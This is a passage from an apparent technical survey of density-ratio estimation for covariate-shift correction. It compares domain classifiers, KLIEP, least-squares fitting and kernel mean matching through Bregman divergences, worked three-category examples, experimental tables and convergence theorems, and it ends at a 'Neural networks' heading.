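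The objective is convex if the predictor's loss ℓ is non-negative and its logarithm is convex. Each term of the first sum is then convex because it is the exponential of a convex function, u'x_i + log ℓ. The exponential loss, exp(−yθ'x), meets this condition. The logistic, hinge and squared losses do not, so the optimiser may stop at a local minimum. Bickel and colleagues found that starting from an ordinary logistic regression worked well in practice.

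A more serious problem is that the optimiser can lower the first sum by reducing the weights of examples that the predictor gets wrong. Suppose the samples are equal, there are no penalties, and each category has its own domain coefficient. For a category with a fixed loss L, the fitted weight ŵ then satisfies

Lŵ² + (1 + L)ŵ = w,

which gives ŵ = w only if L is zero. With the losses from the three-category example, the weights are 0.30, 0.74 and 1.85 instead of 1/3, 1 and 5. After rescaling, the estimated deployment loss is 0.30 instead of 0.38. More data would not remove this bias. Bickel and colleagues do state that the predictor is consistent, but only when u has its true value, which the joint fit does not ensure.

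Domain classifiers are also related to KMM through the support vector machine (SVM), which finds a boundary between two classes and gives each example a coefficient for its influence on that boundary. If we train an SVM to separate training inputs from deployment inputs and fix the coefficients of all the deployment inputs at n_tr/n_te, optimising the remaining coefficients is exactly the KMM program with ε = 0. The SVM's upper limit on the coefficients becomes the cap B. KMM uses these coefficients directly as weights, whereas a domain classifier computes its weights from the predicted odds.

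Bickel and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

In the spam-filtering experiment, classifiers were trained on 1,000 emails from various sources and adapted to each of nine users' inboxes using 32 to 2,048 unlabelled emails. The unweighted classifier had an AUC of 0.994. With about 1,000 unlabelled emails, the joint method with exponential loss reduced the gap to a perfect AUC of 1 by 30% on average. The two-step version and KMM did about as well, but weighting by the ratio of two kernel density estimates was no better than not weighting.

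The text classification task was to tell machine-learning papers from networking papers. The training set had 812 papers from before 1996, the deployment set had 1,285 later ones, and the vocabulary had about 40,000 distinct words. The joint method reduced the gap by 15%, starting from an AUC of 0.998. KMM did far worse than no weighting.

In the landmine detection experiment, classifiers were trained on one minefield and deployed on another, using nine radar features, for 808 pairs of fields. The AUC was only 0.64 without weighting, and weighting raised it by a few thousandths. Among the methods with a logistic predictor, KMM did best.

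The joint method was at most slightly better than fitting in two steps. On spam, the difference was significant only for the exponential loss with at least 512 unlabelled emails. These comparisons used labelled data from a similar shift, such as emails from another user's inbox, to choose the settings. Without such data, the two-step method is much easier to tune, because the domain classifier can be chosen using held-out log loss. The two-step method also works with any predictor that accepts weights, and Bickel and colleagues themselves suggest that it may be the most useful in practice.

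### Choosing a classifier

Logistic regression gives the right ratio if log w is linear in the features. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that this holds when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, as two Gaussians do. The features must still be chosen correctly, as with log-linear KLIEP. The paper also bounds the number of samples needed.

Mittal and Gupta show how well logistic regression can work. They wanted prediction sets for a fixed model of a robot's movements to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. They drew data from 192 recorded movements so that deployment favoured large movements, with log w linear in a rank-based measure of movement size. Under the strongest shift, unweighted sets contained the outcome only 55.0% of the time. Weights from logistic regression raised this coverage to 90.9%, close to the 91.0% achieved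 with the true ratio. Capping the weights at 5 reduced coverage to 83.8%, because the true ratio went up to 20.

Quantile-based caps can be just as harmful. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and clips the resulting weights at their 5% and 95% quantiles. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the 5% of training inputs with the largest true ratios account for 76% of the deployment distribution. Clipping at the 95% quantile would cap the ratio at about 6 and reduce these inputs' share of the total weight to 56%.

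Boosted trees can fit thresholds and interactions that logistic regression misses. In the bean experiment, logistic regression was almost perfect for the shift in one measurement, where log w is linear in the features. For the shift towards hard beans, it barely improved on no weighting, which would underestimate the error rate by 0.187. Meghrazi and Li also used features computed by image classifiers, with clean images for training and corrupted ones for deployment. In cases where the samples were not nearly separable, the average error in the estimated error rate was 6.4 percentage points without weights, 5.4 with logistic regression, 4.8 with a small neural network and 4.2 with boosted trees.

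Kernel logistic regression models the log odds as a weighted sum of kernels. It can fit smooth non-linear ratios and its training objective is convex, but it has a coefficient for every pooled input, so it becomes slow on large samples. Neural networks scale better and can learn their own features, but they are often overconfident, as Deshpande and Kuleshov note, and flexible enough to separate the two samples. Cross-fitting and checking the held-out probabilities matter most for neural networks.

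The nearest-neighbour method in Loog (2021), *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting*, is much simpler. It treats each training input as its own class and assigns every deployment input to the nearest one. A training input's weight is the number of deployment inputs assigned to it, plus 1 in a smoothed version. Loog compared this method with KLIEP, uLSIF and kernel density estimates on 14 small datasets. With quadratic discriminant analysis as the predictor, the smoothed version had the lowest error in 16 of 28 comparisons, and KLIEP and uLSIF sometimes returned no usable weights. But Loog didn't include the unweighted predictor, so the comparison doesn't show whether weighting helped. Adding 1 to every count also pulls the weights towards uniform, which may explain part of the smoothed version's advantage.

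## How the objectives are related, and where they disagree

KLIEP, least-squares fitting and logistic domain classifiers start from different problems, but each fits the estimated ratio to the true one by minimising a Bregman divergence. The methods differ in the convex function that defines the divergence. *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2011) describes this shared framework.

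### One objective for three methods

Take a strictly convex function f with derivative f′. The tangent to f at ŵ lies below the curve everywhere else. The Bregman divergence is the gap between the curve and this tangent at the true ratio w, averaged over the training distribution:

D_f(w, ŵ) = E_p[f(w) − f(ŵ) − f′(ŵ)(w − ŵ)].

It is zero only when ŵ equals w. The term f(w) does not affect the fit, and the identity that justified weighting the loss turns E_p[w·f′(ŵ)] into E_q[f′(ŵ)]. That removes the unknown ratio, and the remaining terms need only the two samples:

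minimise (1/n_tr) Σ_i [f′(ŵ(x_i))ŵ(x_i) − f(ŵ(x_i))] − (1/n_te) Σ_j f′(ŵ(x'_j)).

Substituting three choices of f gives the three methods, up to constants.

| Method | f(t) | Objective with exact averages |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (t − 1)²/2 | ½E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ] |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_p[ŵ] − E_q[log ŵ] |
| Logistic classifier | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_p[log(1 + ŵ)] + E_q[log(1 + 1/ŵ)] |

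The KLIEP row has no normalisation constraint, but one is rarely necessary. Multiplying ŵ by a constant c changes the objective to c·E_p[ŵ] − log c plus terms without c, and this is lowest when c·E_p[ŵ] = 1. Any model that allows rescaling therefore has E_p[ŵ] = 1 at the minimum. The logistic row is the domain classifier's log loss, with s = ŵ/(1 + ŵ) and equal weight on the two samples.

With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to contain w, all three objectives have the same minimiser. Otherwise the second derivative f″ determines how they trade off errors, because the gap at a single input equals

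∫ (w − c) f″(c) dc, with c running from ŵ to w.

When an estimate differs from the true ratio, the penalty weights each value c between them by f″(c). This weight is 1 for least squares, 1/c for KLIEP and 1/(c(1 + c)) for the logistic loss. Least squares therefore penalises an error of 0.1 equally at every ratio, while the other two penalise it less when the ratio is large.

### Any proper classification loss will do

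A classification loss is proper if its expected value is lowest at the true probability. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, proved that minimising essentially any such loss also minimises a Bregman divergence to the density ratio.

Menon and Ong start from the known result that, with equal samples, a classifier's excess loss over the best possible classifier is a Bregman divergence between the true and estimated probabilities, averaged over the pooled distribution. They then change variables from probabilities to ratios. If g is the convex function for probabilities, the matching function for ratios is f(t) = (1 + t)·g(t/(1 + t)), and the divergence between the two probabilities equals the divergence between the true ratio w and the estimated ratio ŵ, divided by 1 + w. The pooled density is p(x)(1 + w(x))/2, so the factor 1 + w cancels.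 The excess loss therefore equals ½D_f(w, ŵ) averaged over the training distribution, which is where the analyst will use the weights.

Converting probabilities to odds magnifies errors, but the classification loss already accounts for this in a known way. KLIEP and LSIF are also proper classification losses, with ŵ/(1 + ŵ) as the predicted probability.

The next table gives f″ at the three true ratios of the running example, relative to its value at a ratio of 1. The last two rows are for losses discussed below.

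| Loss | f″(c), up to a constant | At 1/3 | At 1 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KLIEP | 1/c | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Exponential (boosting) | c^(−3/2) | 5.2 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Logistic | 1/(c(1 + c)) | 4.5 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Squared error on the class label | 1/(1 + c)³ | 3.4 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Power loss, exponent 2 | c | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| Exponential weight | exp(2c) | 0.26 | 1 | 2,981 |

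To check that these functions describe what a loss does, Menon and Ong built three losses, each putting 100 times as much weight on ratios within 0.2 of a target ratio of 0.5, 1 or 2. They fitted a linear model, which could not match the true ratio everywhere, to 50,000 points from each distribution. Each loss gave its smallest errors around its target ratio.

Unequal sample sizes also change the trade-off. If the classifier pools the samples without reweighting them, the logistic loss has f″(c) proportional to 1/(c(1 + ρc)), where ρ = n_te/n_tr. When training inputs greatly outnumber deployment inputs, ρ is close to zero and the classifier behaves like KLIEP. A large deployment sample shifts the emphasis further towards small ratios.

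### Where kernel mean matching fits

KMM does not minimise a divergence of this form, because its objective compares errors at pairs of inputs. Writing its distance in terms of the true ratio gives

‖E_p[ŵ(x)Φ(x)] − E_q[Φ(x)]‖² = E[(ŵ(x) − w(x)) k(x, x') (ŵ(x') − w(x'))],

where x and x' are independent draws from p. This is a squared error that the kernel has smoothed, so errors of opposite sign at neighbouring inputs partly cancel. Least squares charges for each of them separately.

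In the three-category example, if the kernel is 1 within a category and 0 otherwise, KMM minimizes the distance Σ p²(ŵ − w)², summed over categories, while least squares minimizes Σ p(ŵ − w)². Category C makes up a tenth of the training distribution, so its squared error counts a tenth as much under KMM as under least squares. If each category's weight can vary freely, both methods can reach zero error, so this difference doesn't matter.

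In their 2010 review, Sugiyama and colleagues classify KMM as moment matching and note that moment matching extends to other divergences, which brings it close to the Bregman framework. They still prefer fitting the ratio directly because it has a natural cross-validation criterion and is numerically more stable.

### The three categories with too simple a model

In the table, the categories A, B and C are coded as k = 0, 1 and 2, and each model has only two coefficients, a and b. In the usual pairings, set out in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* (Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues, 2009), least squares and KLIEP fit ŵ = a + bk, while logistic regression fits ŵ = exp(a + bk). Comparing only these pairings would mix up the effect of the loss with that of the model, so the table gives every combination of loss and model, using exact averages and equal samples. The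 last column rescales the weights to average 1 before estimating the deployment loss.

| Model | Loss | A | B | C | Estimated deployment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | | 0.33 | 1 | 5 | 0.38 |
| a + bk | Least squares | 0.11 | 1.89 | 3.67 | 0.34 |
| a + bk | KLIEP | 0.30 | 1.70 | 3.09 | 0.31 |
| a + bk | Logistic | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.79 | 0.30 |
| a + bk | KMM | 0.33 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
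| exp(a + bk) | Least squares | 0.24 | 1.08 | 4.97 | 0.39 |
| exp(a + bk) | KLIEP | 0.29 | 1.17 | 4.74 | 0.37 |
| exp(a + bk) | Logistic | 0.31 | 1.16 | 4.39 | 0.36 |

Within each model, going from least squares to KLIEP to the logistic loss makes the ratio for A more accurate and the ratio for C less accurate, as expected from the values of f″. But the model matters more than the loss, since changing the loss moves the ratio for C by at most 0.9, while changing from the linear to the log-linear model moves it by 1.3 to 1.7. Someone who compared only the usual pairings of loss and model would conclude that logistic regression is best at large ratios, although its loss gives them the least weight of the three.

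The log-linear model fits well here because the logarithms of the true ratios, −1.10, 0 and 1.61, lie close to a straight line. If the ratios had risen in equal steps, the linear model would have fit them exactly, and the log-linear model would not have.

Sample sizes matter less. If the pooled data contain ten times as many deployment inputs as training inputs, the classifier's log-linear ratio for C falls from 4.39 to 4.19. With far more training inputs than deployment inputs, the ratio rises toward KLIEP's 4.74.

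In their review, Sugiyama and colleagues recommend logistic regression when its model is correct, citing a 1998 proof by Qin that it then has the lowest large-sample variance in a broad class of estimators. When the model is wrong, they prefer KLIEP or least squares. The example supports this preference only weakly. KLIEP's estimated loss is slightly better than logistic regression's when they use the same log-linear model, but the misspecified logistic regression beats both KLIEP and least squares in their usual linear form.

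*Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (Zellinger, 2024) gives a condition for convexity on f and on the function that turns the model's output into a ratio. Applied to the table, it shows that KLIEP is convex with either model, least squares only with the linear one, and the logistic loss only with the log-linear one. The two non-convex combinations are easy to solve with two coefficients, but in a larger problem the optimiser could stop at a local minimum.

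### How the losses compare on data

Menon and Ong mention a theoretical reason to prefer least squares. Cortes and colleagues had earlier bounded the extra error of a kernel-based learner by the expected squared error in its weights, which least squares minimises directly.

Their experiments do not show it to be clearly better than the alternatives. One task was a one-dimensional regression much like Huang and colleagues' first experiment, with 200 points from each distribution. The other was to predict whether Amazon reviews were positive, training on 3,000 book reviews and testing on electronics reviews, with the text reduced to 100 features. The table shows squared error divided by the variance of the outputs for the regression, and the share of positive–negative pairs ranked in the wrong order for the reviews, both averaged over 25 runs.

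| Loss for the ratio | Regression | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1.27 | 0.158 |
| KLIEP | 0.69 | 0.150 |
| LSIF | 0.77 | 0.150 |
| LSIF, bounded gradient | 0.80 | 0.152 |
| uLSIF | 0.70 | 0.137 |
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.132 |
| Squared error on the class label | 0.68 | 0.131 |
| Exponential | 0.67 | 0.202 |
| Power loss, exponent 2 | 1.11 | 0.154 |

Squared error on the class label did well on both tasks, even though it gives large ratios very little weight. The exponential loss did best on the regression task but worse than no weighting on the reviews. LSIF and uLSIF share a loss, and here they differ only in that LSIF keeps the ratio non-negative during fitting, while uLSIF truncates it afterwards. Yet on the reviews, the gap between them is wider than the gap between uLSIF and the logistic loss. The version of LSIF with a bounded gradient, which uses ŵ = √(2v + 1) − 1 for a linear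 score v, also has the same f″ and performed much like LSIF.

All the losses used the same fixed penalty, which restrains some losses more than others, so part of these differences may come from regularisation. Two tasks are also too few to rank the losses.

### Losses that favour large ratios

Large ratios belong to the training examples that count most, so it seems wasteful for a loss to neglect them. Zellinger proves that once the analyst has chosen f and the function from model output to ratio, only one classification loss fits, apart from terms that do not affect the result. This gives a recipe for building losses with an increasing f″. The main example is f″(c) = exp(2c), with the ratio modelled as ŵ = ½ log(2h), where h is the function being fitted. The objective is then convex in h:

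minimise E_p[½h(log(2h) − 1)] − E_q[h].

Fitting the linear model of the three categories with this weight, while keeping the ratios non-negative, gives ratios of 0, 2.49 and 4.98 for A, B and C. The ratio for C is almost exact, but B's is two and a half times its true value and A gets no weight. The estimated loss after rescaling is 0.36, better than the 0.34 from least squares, largely because C has the highest loss and makes up half of the deployment population.

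The emphasis can become extreme. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, exp(2c) is about 10²⁴ times larger at the peak ratio of 28.8 than at a ratio of 1, so the fit would depend almost entirely on the region around the peak, where there are hardly any training points. Zellinger leaves open how many samples such losses need.

In an illustration with a deliberately misspecified ratio, Zellinger used the estimated weights to fit a curve. The squared error in deployment was below 0.040 with the exponential weight and above 0.067 with the logistic loss. A larger test covered 484 tasks and 9,174 neural networks. For each task, one of 11 domain-adaptation methods had trained networks with different settings, and importance weights were then used either to select one network or to combine them all. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. KuLSIF is the kernel version of uLSIF.

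| Data and use of the weights | Boosting loss | KuLSIF | Logistic | Exponential weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, select | 77.3 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| Amazon reviews, combine | 76.6 | 78.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Motion sensors, select | 74.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Motion sensors, combine | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 72.2 |
| Images, select | 51.3 | 51.4 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Images, combine | 51.9 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 52.2 |

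The new loss was among the best in 56% of the comparisons, against 23% for KuLSIF, but its average lead never exceeded 0.8 percentage points. The choice of loss made little difference when selecting a single network. On the motion-sensor data, training without any adaptation reached an average accuracy of 73.2%, which was higher than combining the networks under any of the losses.

These gains may come from the logarithm in ŵ = ½ log(2h) rather than from the emphasis on large ratios. The logarithm keeps the ratio from growing quickly, and in a small example with ten points it prevented the extremely large estimates that KuLSIF gave under weak regularisation. Menon and Ong's power loss with exponent 2 also favours large ratios, but it helped much less than the standard losses on the regression task. On current evidence, this approach is an option when the standard losses visibly underestimate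 large ratios, but a poor default.

### Robust power divergences

Sugiyama and colleagues used the framework to develop a robust method based on the power divergence, whose objective is

E_p[ŵ^(1+β)]/(1 + β) − E_q[ŵ^β]/β.

The objective with parameter β approaches KLIEP's as β goes to 0 and equals the least-squares objective at β = 1. Menon and Ong report that setting β above 1 may make the estimate more robust to outliers, but possibly less statistically efficient.

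In the gradient, each deployment point x' contributes a term that raises the fitted ratio at x', with weight proportional to ŵ(x')^(β−1). Under KLIEP (β = 0) the weight is 1/ŵ(x'), so a point where the fitted ratio is almost zero has a very large influence. This is why the single miscoded input at x = 20 affected KLIEP so much. Under least squares (β = 1) the weight is constant, and with β = 2 it falls to zero as the ratio does.

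Since f″(c) is proportional to c^(β−1), the values of β that resist these outliers also favour large ratios. With β = 2, the linear model gives 0, 2.09 and 4.18 for the three categories, which after rescaling are the same weights as with exp(2c). The drawback of this resistance under covariate shift is that genuine deployment inputs also lose their influence wherever the current estimate is too low. The objective is also not convex in ŵ when β exceeds 1. Menon and Ong restore convexity for β = 2 by modelling the ratio as √(2v).

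### Networks with explicit constraints

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* builds two properties of the true ratio into a neural network trained with the least-squares objective. For chosen functions ψ_j, the network must satisfy

E_p[ŵ] = 1 and E_p[ŵψ_j] = E_q[ψ_j].

For each constraint, let g be the amount by which the network violates it. The training objective gains a term λg plus a multiple of g². After each step, λ changes in proportion to g, so the penalty for a persistent violation keeps growing. This "augmented Lagrangian" avoids the very large penalties that g² terms alone would require.

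The linear least-squares fit to the three categories already satisfies both constraints, averaging 1 and matching the deployment mean of k, because these conditions are its two gradient equations. The log-linear least-squares fit averages only 0.96. Imposing both constraints on the log-linear model would determine its two coefficients, so every loss would give KLIEP's values of 0.29, 1.17 and 4.74. A network has far more coefficients than constraints, so its fit would still depend on the loss.

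The method also penalises the average of ŵ² to keep the effective sample size from falling too far. If the model is fully flexible, the penalty is (η/2)E_p[ŵ²] and normalisation is the only constraint, then the solution is (w + η)/(1 + η). This pulls every ratio towards 1. With η = 0.1, the ratio for C falls from 5 to 4.64 and the estimated deployment loss falls from 0.38 to 0.36. Adding constraints on other averages limits this bias for the functions those constraints cover.

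The first test drew 10,000 points from each of p = N(0, 1) and q = N(μ, 1), with μ set to 0.5, 1.5 or 2. It matched the averages of x and x². At μ = 2, the true weights leave an effective sample size of about 183. The second test used two tabular datasets with naturally occurring shifts, and the network led to fewer deployment errors than unweighted training and classical ratio estimators.

Enabe and Provasi, who developed the method, set their success criteria in advance, and the results met all but one. The unmet criterion concerned an error bound, which held less often than required when the labels had also shifted, a change that violates the covariate-shift assumption. The Gaussian test shows that the training procedure works, but it gives little reason to use a network because the true ratio there is exp(μx − μ²/2), which log-linear KLIEP can represent exactly with x as its only feature.

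## What is proved about convergence

Convergence theorems for density-ratio estimators measure error in three ways. Some bound the distance between ŵ and w as functions, averaged over the training distribution. Some bound the errors in the weights at the training points. Others bound only the error in the end result, either the weighted average loss or the deployment loss of the fitted model. Covariate-shift correction needs only the end result to be right, but most of the theorems concern the ratio.

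### How accurate the weights have to be

In the three-category example, weights of 0, 1.83 and 4.5 are wrong in every category, yet they average 1 and give the correct deployment loss of 0.38. For another model, with losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the same weights give a deployment loss of 0.155 instead of the correct 0.17. Evaluating one fixed model requires only one accurate average, but training compares many models and requires an accurate average for each.

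How accurate the weights must be depends on which losses can occur. If the expected loss L can be any function between −C and C, the largest possible error in its weighted average is C·E_p|ŵ(x) − w(x)|, so the weights have to be accurate on average. If L lies in an RKHS and has norm at most M, the error is at most M times the MMD, as in the earlier bound for KMM, and the MMD can be small even when many weights are far off. Theorems for KMM therefore make assumptions about the loss, while those for the other methods mostly make assumptions about the ratio.

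### KLIEP

Sugiyama and colleagues measure KLIEP's error by the Hellinger distance h, where

h² = E_p[(√ŵ(x) − √w(x))²].

The KLIEP convergence proof uses the Hellinger distance h between ŵ and w instead of the KL divergence because log ŵ falls without limit as ŵ approaches zero, which rules out the standard proof techniques. When ŵ and w both average 1 under p, E_p|ŵ − w| is at most 2h, so a bound on h also limits the error in the weighted average of any bounded loss.

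Their main theorem assumes that the true ratio lies between two positive constants. It also limits the complexity of the model. Approximating every function in the model to within ε may take a number of functions that grows like exp(ε^(−γ)), where γ is below 2. If both samples have size n and the model can represent the true ratio, then h shrinks like

n^(−1/(2+γ)).

If the model can only approximate the ratio, an approximation error comes on top. With unequal samples, the smaller one determines the rate.

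Halving the error takes 2^(2+γ) times as much data, which is about four times for a very simple model and almost 16 times when γ is close to 2. For the class of all functions of d variables with s bounded derivatives, γ is d/s. The theorem then requires more than d/2 derivatives, so in eight dimensions the ratio needs more than four. Mixtures of Gaussian kernels of a fixed width form a much smaller class. Sugiyama and colleagues show that when the ratio is such a mixture and the inputs are one-dimensional on [0, 1], γ can be arbitrarily small, so the rate is almost n^(−1/2).

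With a fixed, finite set of basis functions, the rate is exactly n^(−1/2), but KLIEP converges to the best function in the model, which may not be the true ratio. For example, the linear model a + bk for the three categories satisfies all the conditions, but its KLIEP fit converges to the inaccurate ratios in the earlier comparison of losses. For this limit, E_p|ŵ − w| is 0.42 and the Hellinger-distance bound 2h is 0.45, so the bound is close here.

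Sugiyama and colleagues also derive the large-sample distribution of the coefficients, which is normal if all the best coefficients are positive. If some are zero, the constraint α_l ≥ 0 cuts the distribution off on one side, and ordinary standard errors no longer apply. KLIEP solutions tend to be sparse, so some of the best coefficients will often be zero.

### Least squares

For uLSIF with fixed basis functions, Kanamori and colleagues derive a learning curve for the expected value of the objective J. This expected value equals J at the best penalised coefficients, plus a constant divided by n_tr, plus smaller terms. Because the comparison is with the penalised solution, the shrinkage described earlier remains under a fixed λ, however large the samples are.

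With λ = 0 in the same example, the formula gives a mean squared error of about 23.2/n_tr for the estimated ratio, or 0.116 with 200 training inputs. Category C accounts for 97% of this error because its estimated ratio has a standard error of about 1.1.

The theorem requires n_te to grow faster than n_tr², which for 200 training inputs suggests far more than 40,000 deployment inputs. This condition keeps the formula simple by making the sampling error in h, the vector of deployment averages, negligible compared with 1/n_tr. Convergence does not depend on the condition. In the example, the deployment sample adds about 3.5/n_te to the mean squared error, so 200 deployment inputs raise the error by 15% and 1,000 raise it by 3%.

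*Statistical analysis of kernel-based least-squares density-ratio estimation* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama, 2012) analyses KuLSIF, the kernel version of uLSIF. It assumes that w belongs to the RKHS, that the kernel is bounded and that the complexity condition holds with γ below 2. The penalty λ must shrink to zero, but more slowly than n^(−2/(2+γ)), where n is the size of the smaller sample. The root mean squared error under p is then of order √λ, which can come arbitrarily close to KLIEP's n^(−1/(2+γ)). With a Gaussian kernel on a closed, bounded region, γ can again be arbitrarily small.

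This result has two advantages over the KLIEP theorem. It bounds the squared error directly, and it lets the ratio fall to zero. Ratios very close to zero are common, since they occur wherever inputs are typical of training and rare in deployment.

### Kernel mean matching

Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, bound the error in the end result. They estimate the average output in deployment by a weighted average of the training outputs. If the output is the loss of a fixed model, this is the deployment loss. Suppose that outputs lie between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most B, the kernel is at most 1, and the expected output given x is a function in the RKHS with norm M. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of KMM is at most

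(1 + 2M) · √(2(B²/n_tr + 1/n_te) · log(6/δ)).

For an error of ε, this takes on the order of (MB/ε)² training points and (M/ε)² deployment points when M is not small.

Yu and Szepesvári's proof separates the error of KMM's weights from the ordinary sampling error that even the true weights would have. Replacing the true weights with KMM's changes the weighted average of the expected output by at most M times the distance between the two weighted kernel means. The true weights bring the training mean close to the deployment sample's mean, by the law of large numbers. KMM's weights bring it at least as close, because KMM minimises the distance to the deployment sample's mean and could have chosen the true weights. The two weighted means are therefore close to each other, so the proof doesn't need to compare individual weights.

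The distance Δ between the two weighted means gives only a loose bound on the difference between the individual weights. The mean squared difference is at most n_tr·Δ²/λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K. In the condition-number test with 500 training points, λ_min was below 0.0001, so this bound is weaker than the one that follows from all the weights lying between 0 and B.

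The constants are loose even for the end result. In the three-category example, B is 5 and M is 0.64. With 200 training and 1,000 deployment inputs, the 95% bound is 2.5, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.05 would take about 500,000 training examples. With the true weights, and if each loss is 0 or 1, about 2,200 examples are enough for that accuracy. Much of the gap comes from the factor B², because the variance of a weighted average depends on the smaller quantity E_p[w²]. In the Gaussian example, B² is 829 and E_p[w²] is 14.9.

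### When the expected loss is outside the RKHS

Yu and Szepesvári regard the assumption that the expected output m lies in the RKHS as impossible to verify and almost certainly false in practice. Without it, they approximate m by a function in the RKHS. With a universal kernel, the approximation can be as close as one likes, but a closer approximation usually has a larger norm, and the bound grows with that norm. They obtain the rate by balancing the approximation error against the norm.

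If the best approximation with norm at most R has an error of order R^(−θ/2), KMM's error shrinks like n^(−θ/(2θ+4)). This rate is n^(−1/4) for θ = 2 and approaches n^(−1/2) as θ grows. KMM can be run without knowing θ.

A Gaussian kernel achieves such a power law only if m has derivatives of every order. For less smooth functions, the bound shrinks as a negative power of log n. If that power is −1, halving the bound requires squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 to a million. Even this slower rate requires m to be continuous, which usually rules out a classifier's error rate.

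Yu and Szepesvári prove the logarithmic rate only as an upper bound on the error. They take it as a warning about the Gaussian kernel, but they don't prove that KMM is ever this slow. They also leave open whether the n^(−θ/(2θ+4)) rate can be improved.

The same caution applies to their claim that KMM converges faster than averaging a regression's predictions over the deployment inputs. The claim rests on a bound for the regression approach that never shrinks faster than n_tr^(−1/4). In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok show that the regression approach can match KMM's sample sizes when the expected output lies in the RKHS. If the fitted function has an average error of ε/B under the training distribution, its average error in deployment is at most ε, because no region is more than B times as likely in deployment as in training. With a regression that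 minimises absolute error, about (MB/ε)² training points are enough. So there is no clear theoretical reason to prefer KMM in this case, although Adil and Błasiok note that KMM often does better in practice.

### From weights to the fitted model

The result on averages applies to a model chosen in advance. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, ask how errors in the weights affect a model trained with them. Their central concept is distributional stability. A learning algorithm has this property if changing the example weights changes the fitted model's loss by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new weights.

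A simple case is fitting a constant to outputs between −1 and 1, with squared error and a penalty of λ times the constant squared. If the weights average 1, the solution is the weighted mean output divided by 1 + λ. Changing the weights by 0.2 on average moves the solution by at most 0.2/(1 + λ). Stronger regularisation reduces the effect of errors in the weights but pulls the model further from the best fit.

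Cortes and colleagues apply the idea to KMM and to a method that groups similar inputs and estimates one weight per group. Yu and Szepesvári explain that the KMM analysis starts from a bound by Gretton and colleagues on how closely the true weights match the two kernel means. Cortes and colleagues turn this into a bound on the trained model's deployment loss. Their analysis also assumes that certain functions lie in the RKHS.

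### Domain classifiers

Adil and Błasiok assume only that the loss is bounded, and put all other conditions on the two input distributions. They give what they describe as the first guarantees for logistic regression that cover every step from the two samples to the estimated deployment average.

The first result shows that dividing two density estimates can work if the denominator is accurate enough. Suppose that the ratio q/p exceeds B/4 for at most a fraction ε of deployment inputs. The estimate of q must be within ε of the truth in total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the densities. The estimate of p must be B times as accurate, within ε/B. If the analyst discards training points whose estimated ratio exceeds B, about (B/ε)² labelled examples are enough to estimate a deployment average with an error of order ε. For two Gaussians in d dimensions that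 are close to each other, about d²/ε² samples are enough.

For logistic regression, they assume that both distributions belong to the same exponential family with D parameters, which makes the log ratio linear in known features. For kernel logistic regression, the log ratio must lie in an RKHS whose kernel is bounded by D. In both cases the number of samples is at most of the order of

B⁴ · D / ε⁸,

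where B now limits the distance between the two distributions.

In the kernel version, either density can be highly irregular as long as the log ratio is smooth. For an error of 0.1, the 1/ε⁸ in this bound is 100 million, compared with 100 for the 1/ε² in the KMM bound. The exponent probably reflects the generality of the proof more than the behaviour of the method, because classical theory gives errors of order n^(−1/2) for a correctly specified logistic model with a fixed number of features. The result shows that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially, but it does not cover a log ratio that the chosen features cannot represent.

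### Unbounded ratios

Liu and colleagues replace the upper limit on the ratio w with the assumption that E_p[w^m] is finite for some m above 2. Their method estimates the relative ratio, caps it and converts it back to w. The root mean squared error for the relative ratio shrinks like n^(−ι/(2ι+1)), where ι measures smoothness relative to the kernel and must be at least 1/2. No method can improve on this rate under these assumptions. With a ridge penalty, the proved rate improves from n^(−1/4) at ι = 1/2 to n^(−1/3) at ι = 1, and then stops improving. With early-stopped gradient descent, it can keep improving as ι grows beyond 1.

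Converting back to w costs accuracy. The exponent in the bound for w simplifies to

(ι/(2ι+1)) · (1 − 4/m),

so the bound shrinks only if m is above 4, although the theorem is stated for any m above 2. For the ratio −log x on [0, 1], the m-th moment is m! for every whole number m, so the moment condition causes no difficulty.

The smoothness condition is more restrictive, because it requires the relative ratio to lie in the RKHS. Near x = 0, the relative ratio for −log x approaches its limit of 1/α more slowly than any power of x, so it does not lie in the RKHS of the usual smooth kernels, including the Gaussian. The method may still work well on this example, but the theorem covers it only with an unusual kernel.

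Liu and colleagues then analyse how this error affects a kernel regression fitted with the estimated weights. If all moments are finite, the regression's convergence rate can come arbitrarily close to the best possible rate for known weights, but this may require many more unlabelled inputs than labelled ones. With n labelled examples, n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each distribution are enough. For 1,000 labelled examples, that is about 32,000 if ι = 1 and a million if ι = 1/2, ignoring constants.

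These results also assume that the true regression function lies in the RKHS. This is the correctly specified case, in which weighting matters least, and the results leave the misspecified case open.

### Neural networks

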